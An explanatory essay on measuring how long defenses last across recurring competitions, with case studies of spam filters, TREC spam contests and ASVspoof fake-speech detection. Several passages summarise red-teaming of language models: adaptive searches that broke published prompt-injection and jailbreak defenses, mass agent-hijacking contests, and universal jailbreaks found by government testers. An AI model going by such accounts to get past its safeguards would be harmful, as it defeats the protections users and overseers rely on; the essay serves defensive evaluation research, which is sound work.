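# How long defenses last in repeated attack-and-defense competitions

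## What it means for a defense to go stale, and how to measure it

Spam filters, malware scanners, fake-speech detectors, image classifiers and language model safeguards all face opponents who can adapt to them. If a filter catches most spam this year, spammers have a reason to write their messages differently next year. Several research fields hold regular competitions in which teams submit defenses or attacks, and organizers repeat them a year or two later with new attacks. The published results show how well older defenses work against the new attacks, which gives a rough idea of how long a defensive improvement lasts.

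A defense here is any detector, filter, training method or safeguard meant to stop an attack. (Speech researchers call it a "countermeasure.") It is hard to tell from scores how long a defense keeps working, because a bad score on a later test can have several causes. Attackers may have found a way around the defense, the later test may be harder for all defenses, or the defense may never have been as good as its first score suggested.

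### How a recurring challenge works

In each edition, or running, of a challenge, the organizers usually release training data, with ordinary examples and examples of known attacks, and a development set on which teams can check their progress. They then score every entry on an evaluation set that includes attacks the teams have not seen. ASVspoof, a series on fake speech, works this way and scores detectors by equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly accepts fakes as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speech. In the 2021 edition, the organizers' best baseline system had an EER of 0.55% on the development data and 9.26% on the evaluation data. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (2022) links this gap to the small number of attack algorithms in the training set. No time passed between the two scores, so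 unfamiliar data alone can cause a large drop in performance, and any estimate of aging has to allow for it.

It also matters who supplies the attacks. When organizers assemble them, they decide how hard the next edition will be, and they may not have any particular defense in mind. In other contests the participants do the attacking. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 red teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses) made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 language models. Such participants see how their target reacts and adjust. Spam researchers can also use the attacks that criminals actually send. Those criminals respond to widely used filters, but on their own schedule, and many keep using old tricks.

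### Static and adaptive attacks

Attackers finalize a static attack before they know the defense and replay it unchanged, whereas they build or tune an adaptive attack against the specific defense they need to beat.

Static attacks tend to make new defenses look stronger than they are. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers developed all existing attacks, and chose their settings, against earlier defenses, so there is a good chance that the attacks will work poorly on a new one. Their example is image classification, where many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the classifier's error. A defense can scramble the gradient without removing any of the images that fool the classifier. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but an attacker who knows about the scrambling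 can recover the direction by querying the classifier and observing its answers. They conclude that resisting non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of these aimed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output, and others to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, exceeded 90% for most of the 12, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two of the defenses emphasized the user's own request, one with special markers and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an automated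 search that adjusted its wording to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The two defenses were as weak when they were published as when Nasr and colleagues attacked them, so the attacks revealed an existing weakness rather than aging. A comparison over time therefore has to hold the attacker's strength roughly constant. If one edition replays static attacks and the next invites adaptive ones, the fall in a defense's score mixes real decay with the correction of an inflated first score, and the two scores alone can't separate them.

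Adaptive results also need careful reading. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defenses with low static rates, but on 40 cases chosen from those already vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on every case was impractical. An adaptive search can also do worse than a static attack. The automated attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) sometimes scored a few points below a blunt, fixed injection, mostly against weak defenses, where its subtler wording was less effective than a plain command. A real attacker can try both, so the relevant success rate for each target is at least the higher of the two.

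### The detector, the method and the idea

"The defense went stale" can describe a trained detector, a method for building detectors, or the idea behind the method.

A trained detector stays fitted to the attacks of one period while the attacks change. Malware researchers measure the effect directly. *TESSERACT* (2024) plots a classifier's performance month by month after training and summarizes the curve as the Area Under Time, which equals 1 for a classifier that stays perfect throughout. This number combines how well a detector performs with how long its performance lasts, so a detector that declines steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over a year gets the same area as one that stays at 0.7.

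A detection method can still work after a particular detector built with it has gone stale. If retraining on recent data restores the score, only the old detector had gone stale, and the defense needs regular retraining. If the score does not recover, the method itself may have gone stale, or the newer attacks may be harder for any method to learn. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) addresses this ambiguity by setting lower and upper bounds on performance. The lower bound comes from a classifier retrained regularly on past data, and the upper bound from a classifier given the most accurate possible forecast of the coming data. Any remedy for concept drift (change over time in the data a model meets, whether or not an adversary causes it) can at best close the gap between them.

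The idea behind a defense has failed when retraining cannot restore the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses for image classifiers from one conference and found that seven depended on scrambled gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Fresh training data would not have rescued these defenses, because the attacks worked around the scrambling itself. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier on attacked images until it labels them correctly, did not depend on scrambled gradients, and the attacks did not overturn its published claims. An idea therefore usually lasts longer than any detector built on it, and when it fails, a whole family of methods fails with it.

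### The cross-edition table and retained gain

The most direct way to observe aging is to keep old defenses and run them on the attacks of every edition, earlier and later. The result is a cross-edition table, with a row for each defense and a column for each edition's attacks. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, did this with six releases of the spam filter SpamAssassin and twelve years of spam. Here is an invented table, with error rates in percent:

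| | Edition 1 attacks | Edition 2 attacks | Edition 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Defense from edition 1 | 4 | 22 | 31 |
| Defense from edition 2 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Defense from edition 3 | 21 | 23 | 4 |

The defense from edition 1 errs on 4% of its own edition's cases and on 22% of the next edition's. Its errors have multiplied by more than five, which sounds like collapse. But the baseline, some simple reference system, errs on 40% in both editions, so the old defense is still a good deal better than nothing. Retained gain expresses this as the share of the original advantage over the baseline that remains. Write E(d, a) for the error of edition d's defense on edition a's attacks, and E0(a) for the baseline's error on those attacks. After k editions,

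retained gain = (E0(d+k) − E(d, d+k)) / (E0(d) − E(d, d)).

In the example, this is (40 − 22) / (40 − 4), or 18/36, so half the gain remains. After two editions, it is (40 − 31) / 36, or a quarter.

Rerunning the baseline on the later edition is essential. Suppose edition 2 had been harder for everyone, so that the baseline's error rose to 50% and the defense's to 14%. The defense's error would have more than tripled, but it would have kept its full advantage of 36 points. The choice of baseline also affects what the result means. If the baseline's owners retrain it for each edition, the comparison shows whether the old defense still beats a simple, up-to-date alternative. A frozen baseline may go stale, and its rising error then makes the defense look more durable than it is. Retained gain doesn't reflect the size of the original gain. A defense that keeps beating the baseline by two points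 for a decade scores a perfect 1, so a report of retained gain should include the original error rates.

Researchers who study ordinary language drift, with no adversary, use similar tables. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) compares the score of a model trained on one period with that of a model trained on the test period, using the same test for both. The rate of degradation is the average change per time step in the difference between the two scores. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) instead reports each model's score relative to the average of all the models on that year's test. Both methods cancel out the difficulty of a particular year, as the baseline does in retained gain.

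The half-life is the time in which the retained gain falls by half. In the invented table it is one edition. With real data the half-life often lies beyond the last observation, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the decline. For example, a defense that keeps 70% of its gain after two years has a half-life of about 3.9 years if it loses the same proportion every year. If it loses the same number of points every year, its half-life is about 3.3 years and its gain reaches zero after about 6.7. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* found linear losses from year to year, but its texts came from people who were not trying to defeat a model. With adversaries the decline may be more abrupt, with no loss until somebody finds a way around the defense.

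### The backward check

The last row of the invented table shows a different failure. The defense from edition 3 errs on 4% of its own edition's attacks, but on 21% and 23% of those from the two earlier editions. If it then erred on 22% of the attacks in edition 4, a reader who looked only at later editions would wrongly conclude that attackers had overtaken it. The defense would be doing about equally badly on attacks from every edition except its own.

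The backward check tests a defense on older editions as well as newer ones. Low error on the old attacks and high error on the new ones indicates aging. High error in both directions means that the defense has learned the peculiarities of its dataset, perhaps a recording level that happens to differ between the real and the fake clips. *MLAAD* (2024) reports an extreme case, in which fake-speech detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on others. Some accuracies fell below 50%, which suggests that the detectors had learned shortcuts from the training data that misled them on other data.

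*Anti-Spoofing Using Transfer Learning with Variational Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports that systems trained on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof did worse on both the 2015 and 2021 editions. The 2021 test contained the same attacks as the 2019 test, but transmission had degraded the audio. Testing only on the later edition would therefore have shown a loss over two years that no new attack had caused.

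Unlike retained gain, the backward check does not require waiting for the next edition. However, a good backward score may only show that the team trained on old editions, which are usually public. A bad score is more informative, unless the baseline also did badly on the same data.

### Time to first break

Often the record contains only the date when somebody first broke the defense, with no error rate to track over time. Medical statisticians have long worked with such data, and their methods apply here too. A survival curve shows the share of defenses still unbroken at each point in time.

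The main complication is censoring. Some defenses were still unbroken when observation stopped, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Leaving them out discards the most durable cases, and treating the last day of observation as the day of failure understates how long they lasted. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains with data from cancer patients. Each time defenses break, one multiplies the current survival share by (1 − d/n), where n is the number of defenses unbroken and under observation just before that moment and d is the number that break.

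In a hypothetical study of five defenses, attackers break four of them, at 2, 4, 4 and 12 months after publication. The fifth is published late in the study and is still unbroken when observation ends six months later.

| Month | Unbroken and observed just before | Breaks | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.4 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unbroken defense counts as at risk in months 2 and 4, then drops out of the calculation. Deleting it from the data would have lowered the estimated survival at four months from 0.4 to 0.25. The group's half-life is four months, the first point at which the curve falls to one half or below. The final drop to zero is not very reliable, because only one defense was still under observation by then.

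Times of this kind usually include many early events and a few very late ones, so the median summarizes them better than the mean. For example, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed* (2026) cites a study by Householder and colleagues of 75,807 catalogued software vulnerabilities, 3,164 of which had public exploit code. The median time to publication of an exploit was 2 days, and the mean was 91. Both figures cover only the vulnerabilities for which an exploit appeared. The other 72,643 are censored, and including them in the analysis would make the typical time far longer.

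Two conditions cause trouble when the subjects are defenses. First, Clark and colleagues stress that a study must state what counts as the event and when the clock starts. Of the nine image defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined, six or seven broke, depending on whether a partial break counts. Second, the Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that events occur independently, but seven defenses that share a flaw and are attacked in the same paper are closer to one observation than to seven.

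The hardest condition to meet is that censoring carries no information, meaning that defenses that drop out of observation must be as likely to fail later as those that remain. Attack researchers choose their targets, and many defenses never attract a serious attempt. *SoK* (2025), a review of defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), notes that only a small fraction of defenses have been evaluated against recent attacks. An untested defense has no recorded break, so it can be mistakenly counted as a survivor. The remedy is to measure survival only up to the last serious test. A defense from 2020 that researchers last attacked, unsuccessfully, in 2021 has one year of demonstrated survival.

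Recurring challenges test defenses only when they run, so they can't show exactly when a defense was broken. Suppose a defense holds at month 24 of a biennial challenge and is beaten at month 48. The break happened somewhere in between, and statisticians call such a date interval-censored. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier method does not apply directly to such data. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* compares two stopgaps, which place the event at the middle or end of the interval, with a method by Turnbull that estimates the survival curve from the intervals themselves. In this example the stopgaps give 36 and 48 months, and no observation favors either figure. The record is even vaguer for a defense beaten at the next edition after its release, which may have lasted anywhere from a few hours to 23 months.

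### Calendar time and attacker effort

Calendar time alone is a poor measure of how long a defense lasts, because a defense that nobody attacks is never breached. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) saw this as the main obstacle to borrowing methods from reliability engineering, where machines wear out or fail in ordinary use. They proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, hours, skill, and preparation away from the target. Researchers would then estimate the distribution of effort needed for a breach. An owner who wants an answer in months must also estimate how quickly attackers will accumulate that effort.

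Suppose a defense has a 50% chance of being broken within 40 hours of skilled work. One hobbyist who spends ten hours a month on it will need four months to reach that point. Twenty people who attack the same defense and divide the work without overlap will reach it in two hours.

The attack success rate gives a success on the first query the same weight as one that used up the whole query budget, so *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) discounts each success by the number of extra steps it took. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per target by the success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak, then divides that by the same figure for the undefended model. An attacker who uses 20 queries per target and succeeds on a tenth of the targets needs 200 queries per success. If the undefended model takes 10, the defense has multiplied the required effort by twenty. The undefended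 model serves as a reference point for effort, roughly as the baseline does for error rates.

Survival curves can also show effort, rather than time, on the horizontal axis. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the attack strategies tried before the first success. If none works within the budget, the case is censored, because the attacker gave up before succeeding. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates in dollars what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. When its search finds none, it reports a statistical lower bound, "more than" a certain sum, rather than claiming that the model is unbreakable.

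Effort curves are difficult to extend beyond the data. In a Gray Swan benchmark, strong prompt injections got past the defenses of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed about 38% of the time, close to the measured rate, but at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. Presumably some targets are much harder than others, or later attempts resemble the ones that have already failed.

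Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and gave their attackers ample computing power. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in the sense that cryptography is. That standard is reasonable for judging claims of robustness, but it is less useful for estimating lifetimes, because it gives almost every defense a lifetime of zero. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows how much the effort required can vary even when every system can be broken. Its testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined, but of two systems released six months apart, the first took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

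Even that comparison is imperfect. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, and its time excludes the hours someone else spent discovering it, whereas the second attack had to be new. Still, both attacks fit into one working day, and an annual challenge would have recorded both systems as broken before the next edition.

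## Spam filters against twelve years of spam

Spam filtering has an unusually long record because people kept both old filters and old spam. The makers of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, archive its past releases. In the *SPAM Archive*, Bruce Guenter has posted the spam sent to a set of bait addresses since early 1998. Calais Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, which they date from 2002 to 2009, on the 2,223,353 messages in Guenter's archive as of February 2010.

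Most SpamAssassin rules are text patterns, such as one that matches misspellings of "Viagra". The filter adds up the scores of all the rules a message matches and marks the message as spam if the total is above a threshold, usually 5 points. Calais Guerra and colleagues switched off the rules that consult blacklists, because copies of the old blacklists were not always available. Their results therefore cover only detection based on the message itself.

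### Six releases against the archive

The researchers first counted how many of the rules introduced in each release matched the average message. The count peaked in the year of the release and then fell, except for version 3.3.0, which was too new to show a decline. The count fell most slowly for rules from the 2002 release.

They also identified which release matched the most rules in each message. By this measure, every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. Version 3.2.0, which they date to January 2007, was the best filter for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of that from 2007. They conclude that spammers start to drop tactics as soon as a new release detects them.

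The timing alone doesn't establish this. Maintainers write rules for spam they have already seen, so a release would probably match the previous year's spam best even if spammers ignored it and changed their messages for other reasons. The drop in 2007 may also come partly from the archive. Guenter notes that one trap address received more and more spam during 2006, all of it duplicates of messages received elsewhere, and that it no longer operated in 2007. Campaigns that hit this trap therefore count for more in the 2006 data. Version 3.2.0 also came out later than the study assumes. McGrail (2007), in *SpamAssassin 3.2.0 released*, forwarded the official announcement on May 2, a third of the way through the year.

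Old releases kept some of their value. Version 3.3.0 was the best filter for 60% of spam messages from 2010, 3.2.0 was best for more than 15%, and the four older releases were best for much of the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers rely on old bulk-mail software or still believe that old tricks work.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them. The table gives the percentage caught by each release, with the study's release years in brackets. The last row is a calculated average, weighted by group size.

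| Group | Share of messages | 2.4.3 (2002) | 2.6.4 (2003) | 3.0.0 (2004) | 3.1.0 (2005) | 3.2.0 (2007) | 3.3.0 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41 | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Caught reliably from 3.2.0 on | 36 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Caught reliably only by 3.3.0 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Hard for every release | 11 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
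| All spam | 100 | 30 | 39 | 35 | 44 | 80 | 87 |

The two newest releases do much better than the older ones, mainly because they catch a kind of spam that became dominant around 2004 and that older releases mostly missed. This kind still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the study, years after version 3.2.0 had begun to catch nearly all of it. If most spammers had been reacting promptly to SpamAssassin, that share should have fallen much further.

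The spam that was hard for every release to catch was common mainly before 2002. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that an even earlier release had nearly eliminated it, and that the maintainers then stopped covering it. The researchers noticed that new rules tended to appear once a kind of spam passed about 10% of the total. Version 3.2.0 caught a third of the hard spam, but version 3.3.0 caught none. This spam was increasing slightly in the last years of the archive.

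The archive contains no legitimate mail, so these figures don't show how often each release would have blocked a genuine message. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. For the same reason, the figures can't be used to calculate a meaningful retained gain.

### A half-life for filter rules

The study also lists how many rules the maintainers added and removed at each release, which permits a rough estimate of how long a rule lasts. Of the 655 rules in version 2.4.3, 308 remained in version 2.6.4 nine months later. If the same proportion of rules disappears every month, the half-life, in which half of them go, is

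half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(1/s),

where t is the time between releases and s is the share of rules kept. For the first pair of releases this gives 9 × 0.693 / 0.755, or about 8 months. The half-lives below are calculations from the study's counts and dates, not results that Calais Guerra and colleagues reported.

| Releases | Months between | Rules kept | Share kept | Half-life in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
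| 2.4.3 to 2.6.4 | 9 | 308 of 655 | 47% | 8 |
| 2.6.4 to 3.0.0 | 11 | 276 of 591 | 47% | 10 |
| 3.0.0 to 3.1.0 | 12 | 341 of 463 | 74% | 27 |
| 3.1.0 to 3.2.0 | 19 | 269 of 500 | 54% | 21 |
| 3.2.0 to 3.3.0 | 29 | 383 of 636 | 60% | 40 |

Some of the release dates are a few months early. Apache SpamAssassin's *Partial Release History* gives September 2005 rather than June for version 3.1.0, and the Apache Software Foundation (2010) announced 3.3.0 in January 2010 rather than June 2009. With these dates, and May 2007 for 3.2.0, the last two half-lives become about 22 and 45 months. The half-lives also depend on which rules are counted. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman compared a larger set of tests and found that only 383 of the 795 in the 3.1 series were also in the 3.2 series. Their count lowers the half-life for that step from 22 months to about 19.

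On these figures, rules lasted about five times as long at the end of the decade as in 2002. Slower maintenance is a likelier explanation than slower change in spam. The foundation described 3.3.0 as the first major code release since May 2007, and maintainers seldom remove rules between major releases. Spam seems to have changed faster over the period. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) sorted the words in the same archive into topics and found that the most popular topic changed more often after 2004 than before. Measured in releases rather than months, the rules' half-life hardly grows, staying between 0.9 and 1.4 releases at every step except 3.0.0 to 3.1.0.

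Removal is an imperfect sign that a rule has gone stale, because the maintainers may have other reasons for removing it. They may drop a rule that still catches spam if it also catches genuine mail or if a newer rule does the same job. A renamed rule looks like one removal and one addition. A useless rule may stay for years because it does no harm. A rule may also stop matching because it worked. Once spammers give up the trick it catches, the maintainers may delete the rule that was discouraging them from using it.

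### Extinction and coexistence

Researchers can track spammers' tricks directly instead of relying on maintainers' decisions. Calton Pu and Steve Webb did this in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) by measuring how often each SpamAssassin rule matched over time. They called it extinction when a trick declined to zero or nearly zero during the study, and coexistence when it persisted to the end even though filters could detect it. They classed curves that fluctuated strongly or mixed several trends as complex. Of 495 rules, 48% showed extinction, 13% coexistence and 39% a complex trend.

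Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 spam messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. They found 51% extinction, 31% coexistence and 18% complex trends. Both studies found that about half of all tricks die out, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. They counted a rule without strong fluctuations as extinct if it matched no messages in the final month, even if it had never matched any.

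Calais Guerra and colleagues compared the frequency of each trick before and after the release that first detected it. Most tricks declined. Invalid message IDs in the style of Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Other tricks spread. Illegal characters in the subject line, for example, rose from 1% to 5% and became less common only after 2008.

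A trick is likely to decline somewhat after a filter rule targets it, even if spammers don't react, because maintainers tend to write rules for tricks that are at their peak. Pu and Webb credited filters with the decline of HTML obfuscation, in which spammers break up words with invisible formatting code. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that the relevant rules first appeared in SpamAssassin 3.0.0, in 2004, and took this as support for that explanation. But the decline had begun at the end of 2003, so this release can't have started it, though other filters may have.

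Five of the ten coexisting tricks they list involve the HELO greeting, with which a computer introduces itself to a mail server. A spammer can reword an advertisement very easily, but the greeting depends on the machines that send the spam and may be harder to disguise. Spammers may also have little reason to abandon a trick that adds only a point or two to a message's spam score, as long as the total stays under the threshold. However, three of the ten rules come from version 3.3.0, and the archive covers only about a month after that version's actual release, which is too short a time to show that those tricks persist.

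Terry Sullivan concluded instead, in *The Myth of Spam Volatility* (2004), that spam changes slowly. Thomas Juntunen (2004), who supplied the data, told the developers of another filter that it came from running SpamAssassin 2.6.1 on some 12,000 messages, all the spam Juntunen had received since late 2000. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan analyzed 2,500 messages using principal component analysis, which condenses many overlapping measurements into a few combined ones. A component that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information about which rules matched, while one that changed captured only 16%.

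Sullivan's result conflicts less with the later study than it seems to. In Sullivan's data, spam messages from any one period appear to differ from each other much more than typical spam differs from year to year, which fits the mixture of old and new tricks that Calais Guerra and colleagues found. Sullivan also relied on the rules of a single release, so the analysis could not detect a new trick that no rule covered. The data ended around the beginning of 2004, just as a kind of spam that old releases missed was becoming dominant.

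Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, tracked words in the spam of 2002 and described some content as constant, some as periodic and some as episodic. "Christmas" surged late in the year, and words from a scam about Nigerian bank accounts surged during one week in spring. A filter that relied on such words would have lost some of its value when the campaign ended, even though nobody had tried to evade it.

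### Contests with replayed and live mail

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the American standards institute NIST, held a spam contest in 2005, 2006 and 2007. According to Cormack and Kołcz's *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (2009), 35 participants submitted filters over the three years, and the organizers tested them on ten collections totaling 721,461 messages.

A test program gives the filter the messages one at a time, in chronological order. The filter decides whether each one is spam and gives it a spam score. In the basic test, called immediate feedback, the program then reveals the correct answer, and the filter can learn from it before the next message. The main measure is the probability, in percent, that a random spam message gets a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. This measure is 0 for a perfect filter and 50 for guessing.

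*The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) lists 53 filters from 17 organizations in the first edition. Bratko's method, which used data compression, performed best that year. In *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack called it "a strong, but not dominant, performer", and a new filter called OSBF-Lua did slightly better in most tests. OSBF-Lua scored 0.03% across the four collections of 2006.

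The 2006 edition also included a delayed test, in which filters received the correct answers 500 to 1,000 messages late on average. OSBF-Lua's error rose to 0.19%, more than six times its rate without the delay. The accuracy of these filters therefore depends partly on getting correct answers about each new spam campaign almost at once.

Twelve groups took part in 2007. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes further tests in which some users never report errors or the filter may ask about only a limited number of messages. *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* (Lynam, 2009) reports new best-performing systems in each of the three years. The later ones used logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard methods for training classifiers. According to NIST, one logistic regression filter from the University of Waterloo had an error of 0.01% on the public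 collection even with delayed feedback. It blocked 0.63% of the legitimate messages and let through 0.12% of the spam.

In 2007 one team also entered its own older system, basically unchanged since 2003, for comparison with three newer techniques (Kato, Langeway and colleagues, *Three Non-Bayesian Methods of Spam Filtration*, 2007). After four years, the old system was still competitive with two of them, somewhat less accurate than compression and somewhat more accurate than the other, but a support vector machine was two to three times as accurate. The old system kept learning from new mail throughout, so this result is about how long a method lasts, not how long a trained filter does.

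The organizers used private mail from the same two people in 2005 and 2006, which allowed a more direct comparison between years. One person's spam had grown by about 50% since 2003–2004, and the other's had tripled within a year. Cormack (2006) judged in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* that the new collections were no harder than the old ones and that "spammers have not defeated filters", although a detailed comparison was still to come.

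Replayed mail can't show how spammers would react to the filters in the contest. The spammers sent every message before the test began, and any attempts at evasion were aimed at the filters that protected real mailboxes at the time. A new filter therefore faces a static attack. Lynam prefers archived mail because researchers can repeat a test exactly, which is nearly impossible with live mail since some filters consult outside services that change as filters use them.

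KDnuggets' *CEAS 2008 Spam Filtering Challenge* (2008) announced two tasks for a contest at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS), one with a live stream of email and one with private collections tested as at TREC. OSBF-Lua came first in the live challenge on both official measures, according to *OSBF-Lua is still the best spam filter in the world* (2008), two years after it had led at TREC. The spam was current, but spammers had little reason to notice the contest or study its entrants. To see spammers react to a particular filter, researchers would have to install it on enough mailboxes to reduce spammers' income.

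Errors in the labels used to score filters also make slow aging hard to detect. Cormack and Kołcz put the best filters' error rate at about 0.5%, while people who sort messages by hand get 3% to 7% of them wrong. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% may appear to have one between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter's true error rate could therefore double without clearly changing its measured score.

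### Filters trained on old mail

TREC's filters kept learning during the test. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) examined what happens when a filter stops learning. They trained a logistic regression filter on one month of a person's mail and tested it on a later month, with a gap of up to seven months for one recipient and about ten for another.

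For the first recipient, who lived in an English-speaking country, the error on TREC's measure was 0.02% with fresh training data, 0.2% with data about six months old, and 0.1% with data about seven months old. For the second, who lived in a French-speaking country, the error rose from about 0.015% to 0.025%, but the confidence interval (0.005% to 0.05%) was so wide that the filter may not have aged at all. With the six-month-old data, the first recipient's filter made ten times as many errors as with fresh data, but its retained gain over random scoring, which has an error of 50%, was still above 99%.

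The researchers also trained the filter on a mix of recent spam and old legitimate mail. It then blocked far more legitimate messages and let almost no spam through, because it had learned to recognize new messages instead of spam. Removing the explicit dates didn't help. To find the remaining clues, they trained the filter to distinguish old messages from new ones and found that it used features such as daylight saving time, server names, software versions and dates quoted in replies.

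After Martins da Cruz and Cormack removed these clues, a filter trained on old spam and recent legitimate mail did nearly as well for the first recipient as one trained on recent mail of both kinds. Training on old legitimate mail did more harm than training on old spam, so most of the filter's decline with age in this case had nothing to do with spammers. For the second recipient, old spam did slightly more harm over much of the period. The researchers caution that they tested only one type of classifier on two people's mail for less than a year.

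They also compared filters that used only the text of the messages with filters that used only the headers, which record how a message was created and delivered. For the second recipient, the text-only filter's error rose from 0.02% to 0.1% as its training data aged, while the header-only filter did almost as well as one that used the whole message. Their tentative explanation is that spammers keep rewriting their messages but still send them through the same kind of network of hijacked computers. This would also help explain why so many of the coexisting tricks in the SpamAssassin study involved the HELO greeting.

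## Detectors of fake speech across the ASVspoof challenges

Banks and call centers can use a customer's voice as a kind of password. The customer enrolls by recording some speech, and a speaker verification system compares later calls with that recording. A fraudster can attack such a system by using text-to-speech software to read any text in the customer's voice, by using voice conversion to make their own speech sound like the customer's, or by playing back a secret recording of the customer. Speech researchers call all of these attacks spoofing. To stop them, the bank needs a separate detector that judges whether the speech is genuine, regardless of whose voice it sounds like.

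The ASVspoof series tests detectors of fake speech. It grew out of a session at a speech conference in 2013 and has had five editions, in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024, the last under the name ASVspoof 5. The organizers and their collaborators make the fakes themselves, whereas the spam in Guenter's archive came from real spammers. The organizers publish the data afterwards, so researchers can test new detectors on old attacks.

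### The five editions

| Edition | Attacks | Genuine speech | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 synthesis and conversion algorithms | Studio recordings | EER |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings | Smartphone recordings | EER |
| 2019 | 17 synthesis and conversion systems; simulated replay | Studio recordings | Tandem cost |
| 2021 | The 2019 fakes sent over phone lines; compressed fakes; replay | Mostly studio recordings | Tandem cost, or EER for compressed fakes |
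| ASVspoof 5 | 32 synthesis, conversion and adversarial algorithms | Audiobooks read by volunteers | Detection cost |

In 2015, entrants trained their detectors on five simple attack algorithms, and the organizers tested the detectors on those and on unfamiliar ones, according to *Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic SpeakerVerification System* (2017). The next edition, in 2017, switched to replay attacks. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) counts 3 types of replay attack in its training data and 57 in its evaluation data, which volunteers collected with many different microphones and loudspeakers. A replayed clip contains a real voice, so it has no traces of speech synthesis for a detector to find. The scores from 2015 and 2017 therefore can't show whether detectors became less effective between the two editions.

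The 2019 edition covered both kinds of attack in separate contests. It was the first to include speech from neural networks, and *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) reports that human listeners could not tell some of the fakes from genuine recordings. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, report that the two baselines had EERs of 8.09% and 9.57% on synthetic and converted speech. The best entry, which combined seven neural networks, had an EER of 0.22%. The top five single-model entries had EERs between 4% and 7%.

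In 2021 the organizers sent the 2019 fakes through telephone and internet-call systems, and their best baseline had an EER of 9.26%. They also added a contest that used compressed audio, like that on social media, and fakes from more sources.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) describes a database that differs from those of earlier editions in most respects. Earlier editions mostly used studio recordings of about 100 people, but this one uses audiobooks that about 2,000 volunteers read at home on their own equipment. The training, development and evaluation sets contain 8, 8 and 16 attacks, with no overlap. Seven of the evaluation attacks are adversarial, meaning that a filter alters an existing fake to mislead a detector or a speaker verification system. The organizers also compressed most of the evaluation clips, some with neural networks.

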